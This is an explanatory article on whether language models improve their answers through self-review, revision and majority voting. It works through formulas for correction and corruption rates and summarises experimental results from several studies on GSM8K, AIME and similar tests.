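# When language models can check and correct their own reasoning, and when majority voting over their answers fails

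## What do self-checking, revision and voting consist of?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The simplest way to use one is to ask a question and take the first answer, but on problems that need several steps, that answer is often wrong. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to get better answers from the same model, without further training, by having it write more. In some methods, the model reviews its answer and rewrites it. In others, a program asks the model the same question many times and returns the most common answer. Both kinds of method can raise or lower accuracy.

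### How a model writes an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which can be as short as one character or as long as a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Tokens are also the usual measure of how much computation a model uses, because the model has to run once for every token it writes.

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding software picks one token and appends it to the text. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. A setting called temperature, or T, moves between the two. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have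 about 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at T = 2. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which gives more or less the same text every time, so a vote among repeated answers needs a temperature above zero.

A chain of thought is a series of written steps that comes before the final answer. The steps matter because the model predicts each new token from all the text so far, its own working included. A reasoning model is one whose training has taught it to write a long chain of thought before answering, and as OpenAI notes, users may never see those tokens. The chains can be very long. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, measured about 290 tokens per solution for a small ordinary model on grade-school word problems. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, ran six reasoning models on competition mathematics and found an average of 5,575 tokens for correct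 solutions and 16,128 for incorrect ones. (Harder problems account for some of that difference.)

A "call" consists of one prompt and the text the model generates in response. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a later call can use an earlier call's output only if a program pastes it into the new prompt. Knowing what goes into each prompt is therefore enough to know what a procedure does.

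### One problem, four procedures

If a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of its 25 pupils, how many pencils are left? The school has 84 pencils and gives away 75, so the answer is 9. An easy mistake is to forget the 3 and subtract 25 from 84, which gives 59. The model outputs below are made up to show how the methods work.

**A single answer** takes one call to the model. The prompt contains the question and may also include an instruction to work step by step or a few solved examples. If the model writes that 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 25 = 59, the user gets 59.

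**Self-Refine** (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) adds a critique and a rewrite, both by the same model. The critique prompt contains the question, the current draft and examples of specific, usable feedback. The model might write that each pupil gets 3 pencils, so 25 is not the number given away. It then writes a new solution, ideally ending in 9, from a prompt containing the question and all previous drafts and critiques. The cycle repeats until the critique contains a signal to stop or the procedure reaches a limit, which Madaan and colleagues set at four rounds. The last draft is the output, even if an earlier one was better. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the critique is right, so the model could accept the wrong answer, 59, or find an imaginary fault in the correct answer, 9.

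Three full rounds take seven calls, one for the draft and two for each round. Later prompts are also longer because they include the accumulated history.

**Reflexion** (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) scores an attempt and works out what went wrong in separate steps. The model attempts the problem and an evaluator scores the result. If the attempt fails, the model receives a further prompt containing the attempt, the score and any notes from earlier rounds, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. In the pencil problem, it might write "I subtracted the number of pupils instead of the number of pencils they received." The next attempt starts again from the question, with the reflections added to the prompt. To keep prompts short, Shinn and colleagues usually stored only the last one to three reflections.

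The evaluator can be the model itself. In Mirzaei's version, the model gets a second prompt to judge whether its final answer is correct, and it must reply with CORRECT or INCORRECT and a sentence of reasoning. With a limit of three retries, the procedure makes at most ten calls, one for the first attempt and three for each retry (a judgement, a reflection and a new attempt). Mirzaei lists the range as one to ten, but an approved first attempt takes two calls because the judgement is also a call. If the model approves its answer of 59, the procedure ends and the user gets 59.

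**Self-consistency**, or majority voting, samples several answers to the same prompt and returns the most common one, without checking any of them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used 40 samples per question in its main experiments, at a temperature above zero. No call includes the output of another. A program extracts the final answer from each chain of thought, discards the reasoning and counts the answers. Suppose five samples end in 9, 59, 9, 56 and 19, where the 56 comes from subtracting 25 + 3 and the 19 from working out 25 × 3 as 65. The vote returns 9, with two votes out of five.

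In the literature, "majority voting" means choosing the most common answer, which needs only a plurality of the votes. Park and colleagues note that on their hardest problems, the winning answer often has less than half. Voting takes one model call per sample, and with enough hardware all the calls can run at once. Self-Refine and Reflexion have to finish each call before starting the next.

### Where the verdict comes from

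Self-Refine and Reflexion both need a way to evaluate answers, and how well they work depends heavily on what provides the evaluation. A model performs self-verification when it judges whether its own answer is correct. If it then revises the answer without new information from outside, it performs intrinsic self-correction, a term that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. External feedback is information about the answer from a person, another model or a tool.

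In the pencil problem, the instruction "check your work" gives the model no information about its answer, but a calculator's result for 25 × 3 does. So does the word "wrong" from someone with the answer key, even if they don't say where the mistake is. An experimenter who uses the known correct answer to decide when revision should stop is using an oracle label. Revision then stops as soon as the answer is right, so it can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. But Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model.

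The same method can use different kinds of feedback on different tasks. In Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests for some programming tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, they compared each attempt with the correct answer to decide whether to retry, so those runs, unlike the programming ones, depended on an oracle label.

Three rates describe what checking and revision do. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that a revision makes right. The corruption rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers, such as the 59 above, that a checker approves. A procedure that revises only the answers its checker rejects will leave these wrong answers unchanged.

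### Choosing one answer out of many

In best-of-N, a judge or a score picks one of N sampled answers, instead of a count of votes. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model, a verifier, to judge solutions. They then generated many candidates per problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. The same paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that many later experiments use. Another version of best-of-N skips the training and asks the original model to choose. Mirzaei's version calls the model eight times to produce solutions and a ninth time, with all eight in the prompt, to choose one.

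Voting and best-of-N can select different answers from the same samples. Voting uses only how often an answer occurs, so a right answer that appears once loses to a wrong one that appears twice. Best-of-N can select that right answer if the judge is good, but a bad judge can make it reject an answer that clearly leads the vote. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare for equality, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Ten essays would all differ, so each would get one vote.

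*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the fraction of problems for which at least one sample is correct. It does not depend on which sample is later chosen as the answer. Programming researchers call the same quantity pass@k, where k is the number of samples. If a model gets a question right with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one right answer in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.2, five tries give 67%. Researchers usually estimate coverage for k samples from a larger pool they have already drawn. If three out of ten samples are right, two picked at random are both wrong with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 47%, so pass@2 for that question is 53%.

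A rule that must pick one of the samples can't have accuracy higher than coverage, because it is wrong whenever no sample is right. Its accuracy equals coverage only if it picks a right answer whenever there is one. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) treats the gap between coverage and voted accuracy as the room for improvement that voting leaves. This gap was moderate in Park and colleagues' experiments. On two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, their six models averaged 60.7% accuracy with a single answer and 75.0% with a vote over 32 samples, while coverage was 83.1%. So in about 8% of cases, the samples included a right answer but the vote returned a wrong one.

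In some fields, a proof checker or a good test suite can pick out a correct sample whenever there is one, so any increase in coverage from extra samples means more problems solved. Bay and Yearick (2026) argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* that such checkers are the exception, and that most systems have to choose an answer without one.

High coverage is also weaker evidence of ability than it looks. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of picking the right option at least once in ten tries. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples.

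### The two hopes

People who use self-checking assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) traces this idea to computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. One of the paper's test problems was graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take a long search, while checking one takes a single pass over the links. If something similar held for language models, a model could catch errors that it could not avoid making. The difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them is usually called the generation-verification gap.

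Stechly and colleagues doubt that the argument applies to language models. It concerns how much work an exact procedure needs, and they suspect that a language model does something closer to approximate retrieval, in which case the complexity of the task should matter little. The pencil problem shows a simpler difficulty. The subtraction 84 − 25 = 59 is correct, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. To catch it, the checker has to read the question properly, which the first attempt failed to do.

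Voting relies instead on a hypothesis from Wang and colleagues that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to end in the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. In the five samples above, the three wrong answers were all different, so the two matching correct answers won. If three of the samples had left out the fact that each pupil gets 3 pencils, the wrong answer, 59, would have won.

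Answer diversity is how widely the samples' final answers spread over different values. Error concentration is the tendency of wrong samples on one question to give the same wrong answer. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) give an example of error concentration in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*. They asked a small open model 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. It answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the correct answer, 42 times, so King won the vote. The other ten samples gave eight different answers.

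## How do the gains and losses from revision add up?

When a model revises its answers to a set of questions, some wrong answers become right and some right answers become wrong. Accuracy rises if the model fixes more answers than it breaks. Both numbers depend on how well the model revises and on how many of its first answers were right, so the same way of revising can raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another.

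### One round

Let p be the accuracy before revision, c the correction rate and g the corruption rate. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the questions and revision fixes a share c of them, which adds (1 − p)c to accuracy. Right answers make up a share p and revision breaks a share g of them, which takes away pg. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pg

Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers (c = 0.30) and breaks 5% of right ones (g = 0.05). On 1,000 questions, a model that starts at 80% accuracy has 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones. It fixes 60 and breaks 40, so accuracy rises to 82%. A model that starts at 95% has only 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. It fixes 15 and breaks 47 or 48, so accuracy falls to about 91.75%.

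Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls this equation an accounting identity. It holds for any set of before-and-after results because all it does is count them. Revision helps when the change is positive, which rearranges to:

c/g > p/(1 − p)

At 50% accuracy the right-hand side is 1, so the correction rate only has to exceed the corruption rate. At 75% it has to be more than 3 times as high, and at 95% more than 19 times. Fixing every wrong answer at 95% would add only five percentage points, so, as Reitich points out, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

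The same condition can be written as p < c/(c + g). With the rates above, c/(c + g) is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%, so revision helps a model whose initial accuracy is below 85.7% and hurts one that starts above it. A weak model can break many of its right answers and still improve. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) reports that a small model broke 19.1% of its right answers on GSM8K but still gained 25.5 points, because it started at 17.4%.

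Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to work out how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. As Reitich shows, the model could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record whether each answer was right before and after revision.

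If a model revises only the answers it flags as wrong, its correction rate c is the share of wrong answers it flags times the share of those it repairs. Its corruption rate g is the share of right answers it flags times the share of those it breaks. A model that flags 60% of its wrong answers and repairs half of them has c = 0.30, and one that flags 10% of its right answers and breaks half of them has g = 0.05. Better detection therefore does little for a model that can't repair the errors it finds. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses this split for factual claims about chemicals and materials, and reports that the model repaired almost none of the errors it flagged about obscure facts it had never learned, unless the system also supplied the right value.

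### Many rounds

After a round, the right answers are the old right ones that survived plus the old wrong ones that the model fixed:

new p = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)c = c + (1 − c − g)p

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended this to any number of rounds by assuming that c and g stay the same throughout. The first step is to find the accuracy L at which a round changes nothing. Setting the new p equal to the old one gives L = c/(c + g), which is also the break-even point from the previous section. Subtracting L from both sides of the equation then gives:

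new p − L = (1 − c − g)(p − L)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from L by 1 − c − g. After t rounds:

accuracy = L + (1 − c − g)^t × (p − L)

With c = 0.30 and g = 0.05, the limit is 85.7%, and each round multiplies the distance to it by 0.65.

| Rounds of revision | Accuracy from a start of 80% | Accuracy from a start of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 82.0% | 91.8% |
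| 2 | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Over many rounds of revision, accuracy levels off at a value that doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Individual answers still change after that. Each round corrects the answers to about 4.3% of the questions and makes the answers to another 4.3% wrong, so accuracy stays steady only because the gains and losses are equal.

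Yang and colleagues call L an upper bound, which is true only for a model that starts below it. When they asked Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" about its GSM8K answers, it gave up right answers more readily. This pushed L below the model's initial accuracy, and accuracy fell.

An oracle label prevents corruption, so g = 0 and accuracy approaches 100%. Each round multiplies the share of wrong answers by 1 − c. With c = 0.30, a model that starts at 80% accuracy reaches 96.6% after five rounds with the label and 85.1% without it, so a large part of the gain in an oracle experiment can come from the label.

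Whether intrinsic self-correction is worth using depends on models' actual rates, which later sections cover. Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because accuracy can't exceed the limit, but the formula alone doesn't support that. If g were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the limit would be 96.8%.

### Do the rates stay the same from round to round?

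Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets, though not on all 64 combinations. They measured the initial accuracy and the two rates from a single round, used them to predict the whole curve, and then ran five rounds in which they just repeated the question. The predicted and measured curves are close in their plots, but they don't report the average error. The match is less impressive for models whose accuracy converges quickly, because most of the change happens in the first round, which was used to set the parameters.

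A second experiment is more convincing. Right and wrong initial answers were planted so that Llama 3 8B's accuracy started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and it converged to the same value each time. Both rates were also nearly constant over the rounds for this model.

There is good reason to expect the rates to change on other tasks. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, and each round of revision corrects half of them at a rate of 50% and the rest at a rate of 10%. The first round fixes 30. The 70 that remain are mostly the hard ones, so the second round fixes only 24% of them, and the third fixes 19% of what is left. The average correction rate has fallen by about a third, even though no question has become harder. This example ignores corruption, which can also drift because the most fragile right answers tend to break first.

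*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports results for agents that plan and run a series of image tools, and try again when they fail. The agents had solved about 62% of tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. The second attempt solved about 21% of the remaining tasks, the third about 17%, and the fourth and fifth about 8% each. At a constant rate of 21%, the agents would have solved 85% of tasks after five attempts. The rate fell partly because, after the third attempt, the agents mostly reused earlier sequences of tools with small changes.

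The kind of mistake also affects how soon the gains run out. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model gained almost nothing after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer calculation errors, which leaves errors in setting up the problem that are harder to fix by rechecking.

In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to each question separately, so each has its own c and g. They had a small reasoning model check and rewrite its solutions to AIME problems in many runs of 80 rounds each. On two of five hard problems, accuracy quickly levelled off with most runs correct. On two others, it levelled off just as quickly with a large share of runs still wrong. On the fifth, it was still rising slowly after 80 rounds. Even if the formula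 is right for every question, an average over such questions can't exactly follow one curve with one limit.

The formula also assumes that the result of each round depends only on the current answer. Yang and colleagues ensured this by putting only the latest answer in each prompt. Self-Refine also includes all the earlier drafts and critiques, so its rates could change from round to round even on a single question.

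### Do the rates carry over to new questions?

Reitich tested how far measured rates carry over, using a procedure in which one model writes a worked solution and another solves the same problem with that solution in its prompt. Gains and losses are counted the same way as in self-correction, though this procedure isn't self-correction. The test used 500 arithmetic problems and two openly available models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral.

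With Mistral's solutions in its prompts, Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers and broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With Llama's solutions in its prompts, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The different starting accuracies explain only part of the contrast, because the two models also fixed and broke answers at different rates. Llama fixed wrong answers at a rate of c = 0.40 and broke right ones at a rate of g = 0.27, which put break-even at about 59%, well below its starting accuracy. Mistral's rates were 0.80 and 0.06, which put break-even at about 93%. A correction rate therefore depends on the whole setup, including the task and the contents of the prompt, and not just on the model.

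A programming experiment shows the same thing with one model. Reitich had Llama revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material written by Mistral.

When the setup stayed the same, the rates predicted accuracy on new samples fairly well. Reitich generated three batches of arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting, estimated the rates from two batches and predicted accuracy on the third. The predictions used the third batch's actual initial accuracy, so they tested only the rates. With separate rates for each level, the average error was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points when a model read its own worked solution, and 2.7 to 5.1 points when it read another model's. The largest error for a single level was 14.4 points.

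Changing the mix of problems caused larger errors. With Llama's solutions in Mistral's prompts, using one pair of rates for all levels was off by only 0.8 points on the original mix, because its errors on easy and hard levels cancelled out. On single-level sets, the average error was 7.1 points, or 3.8 with separate rates for each level. Real questions aren't labelled by level. On GSM8K, Reitich tried six visible features, including question length and sentence count, but they separated the questions only weakly.

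Rough rates can still be good enough for deciding whether to include a revision step. For Mistral's solutions in Llama's prompts, the estimates predicted a loss at every level, and leaving the step out avoided an average loss of 20 points.

Reitich also chained two different steps. Mistral answered with Llama's solution in its prompt, and then Qwen 2.5 checked the answer and replaced it if it looked wrong. Multiplying the rates of the two steps assumes that how Qwen treats an answer depends only on whether the answer is right. Within a batch, the predictions were close on average, although one predicted probability was off by 13 points in one group of problems. On a new batch, using a single set of rates for all groups overestimated final accuracy by 12 points for pairs of linear equations and 11 points for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each group cut those errors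 to 2 and 6 points. Anyone predicting the result of a long chain from measurements of each step would also need to check the final result.

### Retrying until a checker accepts

Some procedures throw away a rejected answer and try again. In the simplest case every attempt starts fresh, with the same chance p of being right. Let a be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and f its false acceptance rate. Each attempt then has a chance pa of producing a right answer that passes and a chance (1 − p)f of producing a wrong answer that passes. Otherwise the loop starts again from the same position. Rejected attempts have no effect on later ones, so the final accuracy is the share of passing answers that are right:

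final accuracy = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a = 0.9 and f = 0.2. If p = 0.3, the chance that an answer is right and accepted is 0.27, the chance that it is wrong and accepted is 0.14, and final accuracy is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%. If p = 0.05, these chances are 0.045 and 0.19, and final accuracy is about 19%. The checker is equally good in both cases, but so many answers to the harder question are wrong that most of the ones it accepts are wrong too.

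*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the same result in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The checker multiplies the odds by a/f, here 4.5. For p = 0.05, the odds go from 1/19 to about 4.5/19. Raising the chance of being right on that question to 90% would take an a/f of 171, so a checker that accepts 90% of right answers could accept only about one in 190 wrong answers.

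If a is higher than f, this loop raises the accuracy of the answers it returns, whatever the starting accuracy. With the same checker, it raises accuracy from 95% to 98.8%, whereas one round of revision in the earlier example lowered it from 95% to 91.75%.

The expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance that an attempt passes. That is 1/0.41 ≈ 2.4 attempts when p = 0.3 and 1/0.235 ≈ 4.3 when p = 0.05. If each attempt takes one call to answer and one to check, the averages are about 4.9 and 8.5 calls.

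In practice, the number of attempts is usually limited. If each attempt passes with chance q and the limit is T, Aksu gives the expected number of attempts as (1 − (1 − q)^T)/q. With a limit of four, that is 2.1 attempts for p = 0.3 and 2.8 for p = 0.05. The loop ends without an accepted answer 12% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts these cases as failures, which lowers the success rates to about 58% and 13%. Raising the limit brings the rates back towards 66% and 19%, but never above them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use this ceiling as their main argument against the idea that a weak model can match a strong one by trying often enough.

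The formula applies to one question at a time, and using an average p gives too high a result. Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, in which 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. An attempt is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Putting the average p of 56% into the formula gives 84%, but applying the formula separately gives 96% for easy tasks and 37% for hard ones, or 72% overall.

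In the same data, programs that pass on later attempts are less likely to be right. Easy tasks tend to pass at once, so most tasks that need a second or third attempt are hard. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are right, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If shipping a wrong program does as much harm as shipping a right one does good, a user should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free.

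The simple formula's assumption that attempts are independent is also weak. Iyengar notes that Llama 3 8B solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer for 96% of the problems. With the success rates measured for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. In Reflexion, notes on earlier failures can raise p on later attempts, or lower it if the notes are wrong, and the formula accounts for neither change.

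Repeated checks have the same problem, because a second check will often repeat the first one's mistake. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of 500 MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. If two checks made their mistakes independently, requiring both to accept would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 4.5 twice and lift the p = 0.05 question from 19% to 52%, but shared mistakes make the gain smaller.

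Liu and colleagues tested a loop that repeatedly checks and revises a solution, accepting it after five passes in a row and giving up after ten failures in a row. They proved that, in a simplified version that never gives up, a wrong first draft ends up right at most half the time if a wrong solution is at least as likely to pass five checks in a row as a rewrite is to fix it. For example, if each check independently passes a wrong solution 60% of the time, the solution has a 7.8% chance of passing five in a row. On a problem where rewrites succeed less often than that, a wrong first draft is more likely to end up wrong than right.

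On nine AIME problems that the model couldn't solve even with a majority vote, the full loop solved two. Revising for 80 rounds regardless of the model's own verdicts, then voting over many runs, solved five. False acceptances caused some of the loop's failures, but giving up too early was the bigger problem.

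## Do models improve their answers when asked to review them?

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models became more accurate when they reviewed and revised their own answers. Later that year, Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments and found that the gains disappeared when the procedure no longer used the answer key. Newer studies have found both gains and losses, depending mostly on the task, the wording of the review prompt and the quality of the first answers.

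### Where the early gains came from

In Huang and colleagues' version, the model answers a question, reviews its answer in a second call, and answers again in a third call with the review in the prompt. They tested this with an oracle label and with the model deciding for itself whether to keep its answer, running up to two rounds in each case.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds with the label | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
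|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the correct labels were used to flag its wrong answers. Random guessing could account for most of this gain, because choosing among the options not yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

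Without the label, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions roughly halved after one round of review. The wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues think that asking for a review pushed the model towards them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Llama 2, a weaker open model, fell from 62% to 36.5% over two rounds. GPT-4's losses are less certain because it was tested on only 200 GSM8K questions, but no model in these tests ended above its starting accuracy.

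Huang and colleagues also objected to comparisons between methods that use different amounts of computation. Their example was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. Two rounds of debate between three copies of GPT-3.5, with nine answers in all, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The researchers who proposed debate had compared it with a vote over three answers, which scored 82.5% in Huang and colleagues' test.

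Their third criticism was that some of the gain from revision came from instructions that belonged in the first prompt. In one of the original Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that every word had to appear, but the feedback prompt had the model identify missing words. When Huang and colleagues reran the task, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the words, the first draft used 81.8% of them, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

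The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier study in which a prompted model's feedback on its own answers worked for general tasks. It noted exceptions, such as tasks whose answers split into separate parts.

### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang tested 29 open models on GSM8K and two sets of yes-or-no questions. The BoolQ questions are about a short passage, and the Corr2Cause questions are about whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. One round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

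Some of the changes were large. Qwen3-Coder gained 27.6 points on Corr2Cause, while Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Random guessing would score about 50% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, so Devstral must have either reversed many correct answers or often failed to give a readable answer, which Zhang counts as wrong.

For six cases, Zhang reports how many answers the models fixed and broke:

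| Model and test | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | +1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | +6.5 |
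| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 301 of 750 (40.1%) | 50 of 1,496 (3.3%) | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 213 of 805 (26.5%) | 49 of 1,441 (3.4%) | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed right answers to wrong ones much less often, but it still lost accuracy because 89% of its first answers were right, which left few wrong answers to correct.

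The smaller model's starting accuracy of 17% is suspiciously low. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.6% for the same model on about 100 GSM8K questions. It also reports 91.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored 40.9% in Zhang's test. Zhang's settings varied from model to model, but at least one GSM8K run limited answers to 256 tokens, fewer than the roughly 290 that Mirzaei's small model needed for an average solution. If many first answers were incomplete or unreadable, revision partly gave the models a chance to finish. Llama's 25.5-point gain is therefore weak evidence that it can find mistakes in a complete solution.

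Similar caution applies to the Corr2Cause gains. Three of the models scored exactly 84.77% before review, probably because each answered "no" every time, which is right for most of these questions. Under the review prompt, models had to correct any answer that the premise did not justify, which also favours "no". Qwen3-Coder's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% could come largely from answering "no" more often.

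An unchanged score can also be misleading. OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, because no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model was prompted to keep its previous answer unless it found a concrete contradiction, and Zhang's program counted 432 unclear replies as decisions to keep the answer.

### How the request affects the answer

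Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review its previous answer and "find problems", which implies that there are some. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that such wording biases a model towards changing its answer. All the models in that study improved with a neutral prompt and a temperature of zero.

But neutral wording alone isn't enough. Huang and colleagues had also told GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, both at a temperature of zero, that their answers could be correct or incorrect, and both models still lost accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo lost the least when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain why. Its accuracy fell by half a percentage point, or one question out of 200.

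Zhang compared five prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, using the same first answers for each prompt. The prompts ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five prompts, and fell least with the neutral one. Stronger encouragement to switch increased the number of right answers that models changed to wrong ones by more than it increased the number of wrong answers they corrected.

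Huang and colleagues suggest why a review request with no new information can make answers worse. If the first prompt was good, the first answer was already the model's best response to the question. The review request adds to the input, so the model then produces an answer that suits the question and the request together. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that review prompts made models waver between answers even on simple factual questions. Repeating the question reduced the problem, as did further training on a few examples.

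A prompt can also give the model a specific check. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Minimal Effort*, Wu and colleagues hide one fact from the question, add the model's answer, and ask the model to work out the hidden fact. In the pencil problem, the model would read that a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils, gives the same number to each of 25 pupils and has 59 left. That works out to 1 pencil per pupil instead of the 3 in the original question, so 59 must be wrong.

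With GPT-3.5, the method scored 14.1 points higher on three arithmetic datasets than a generic self-correction procedure. Since generic procedures often lower accuracy, the method's gain over the model's first answers may be smaller.

### Accurate models can afford very few new errors

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Revision raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6 points, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy, and all four had corruption rates above 0.5%, while the three that held steady or improved were below that rate.

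GPT-4o-mini lost 6.2 points with a corruption rate of about 2%. At that rate, a single round can lower its score by at most about two points, so the loss must have built up over several rounds. Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. The corruption rate fell to zero, and the model gained 0.2 points instead of losing 6.2. The same prompt made almost no difference to models that were already below the 0.5% threshold. It stopped correct answers from being changed to wrong ones but fixed few errors, and Liu and Meng think a higher correction rate would probably take training.

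The break-even corruption rate depends on a model's accuracy and the share of wrong answers it fixes, so 0.5% shouldn't be treated as a general rule. A model with 95% accuracy that fixes a tenth of its wrong answers breaks even when it changes about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, while a model with 70% accuracy that fixes 30% of its wrong answers breaks even at almost 13%. This is why several models in Zhang's tests could break 3% or 4% of their right answers and still improve overall.

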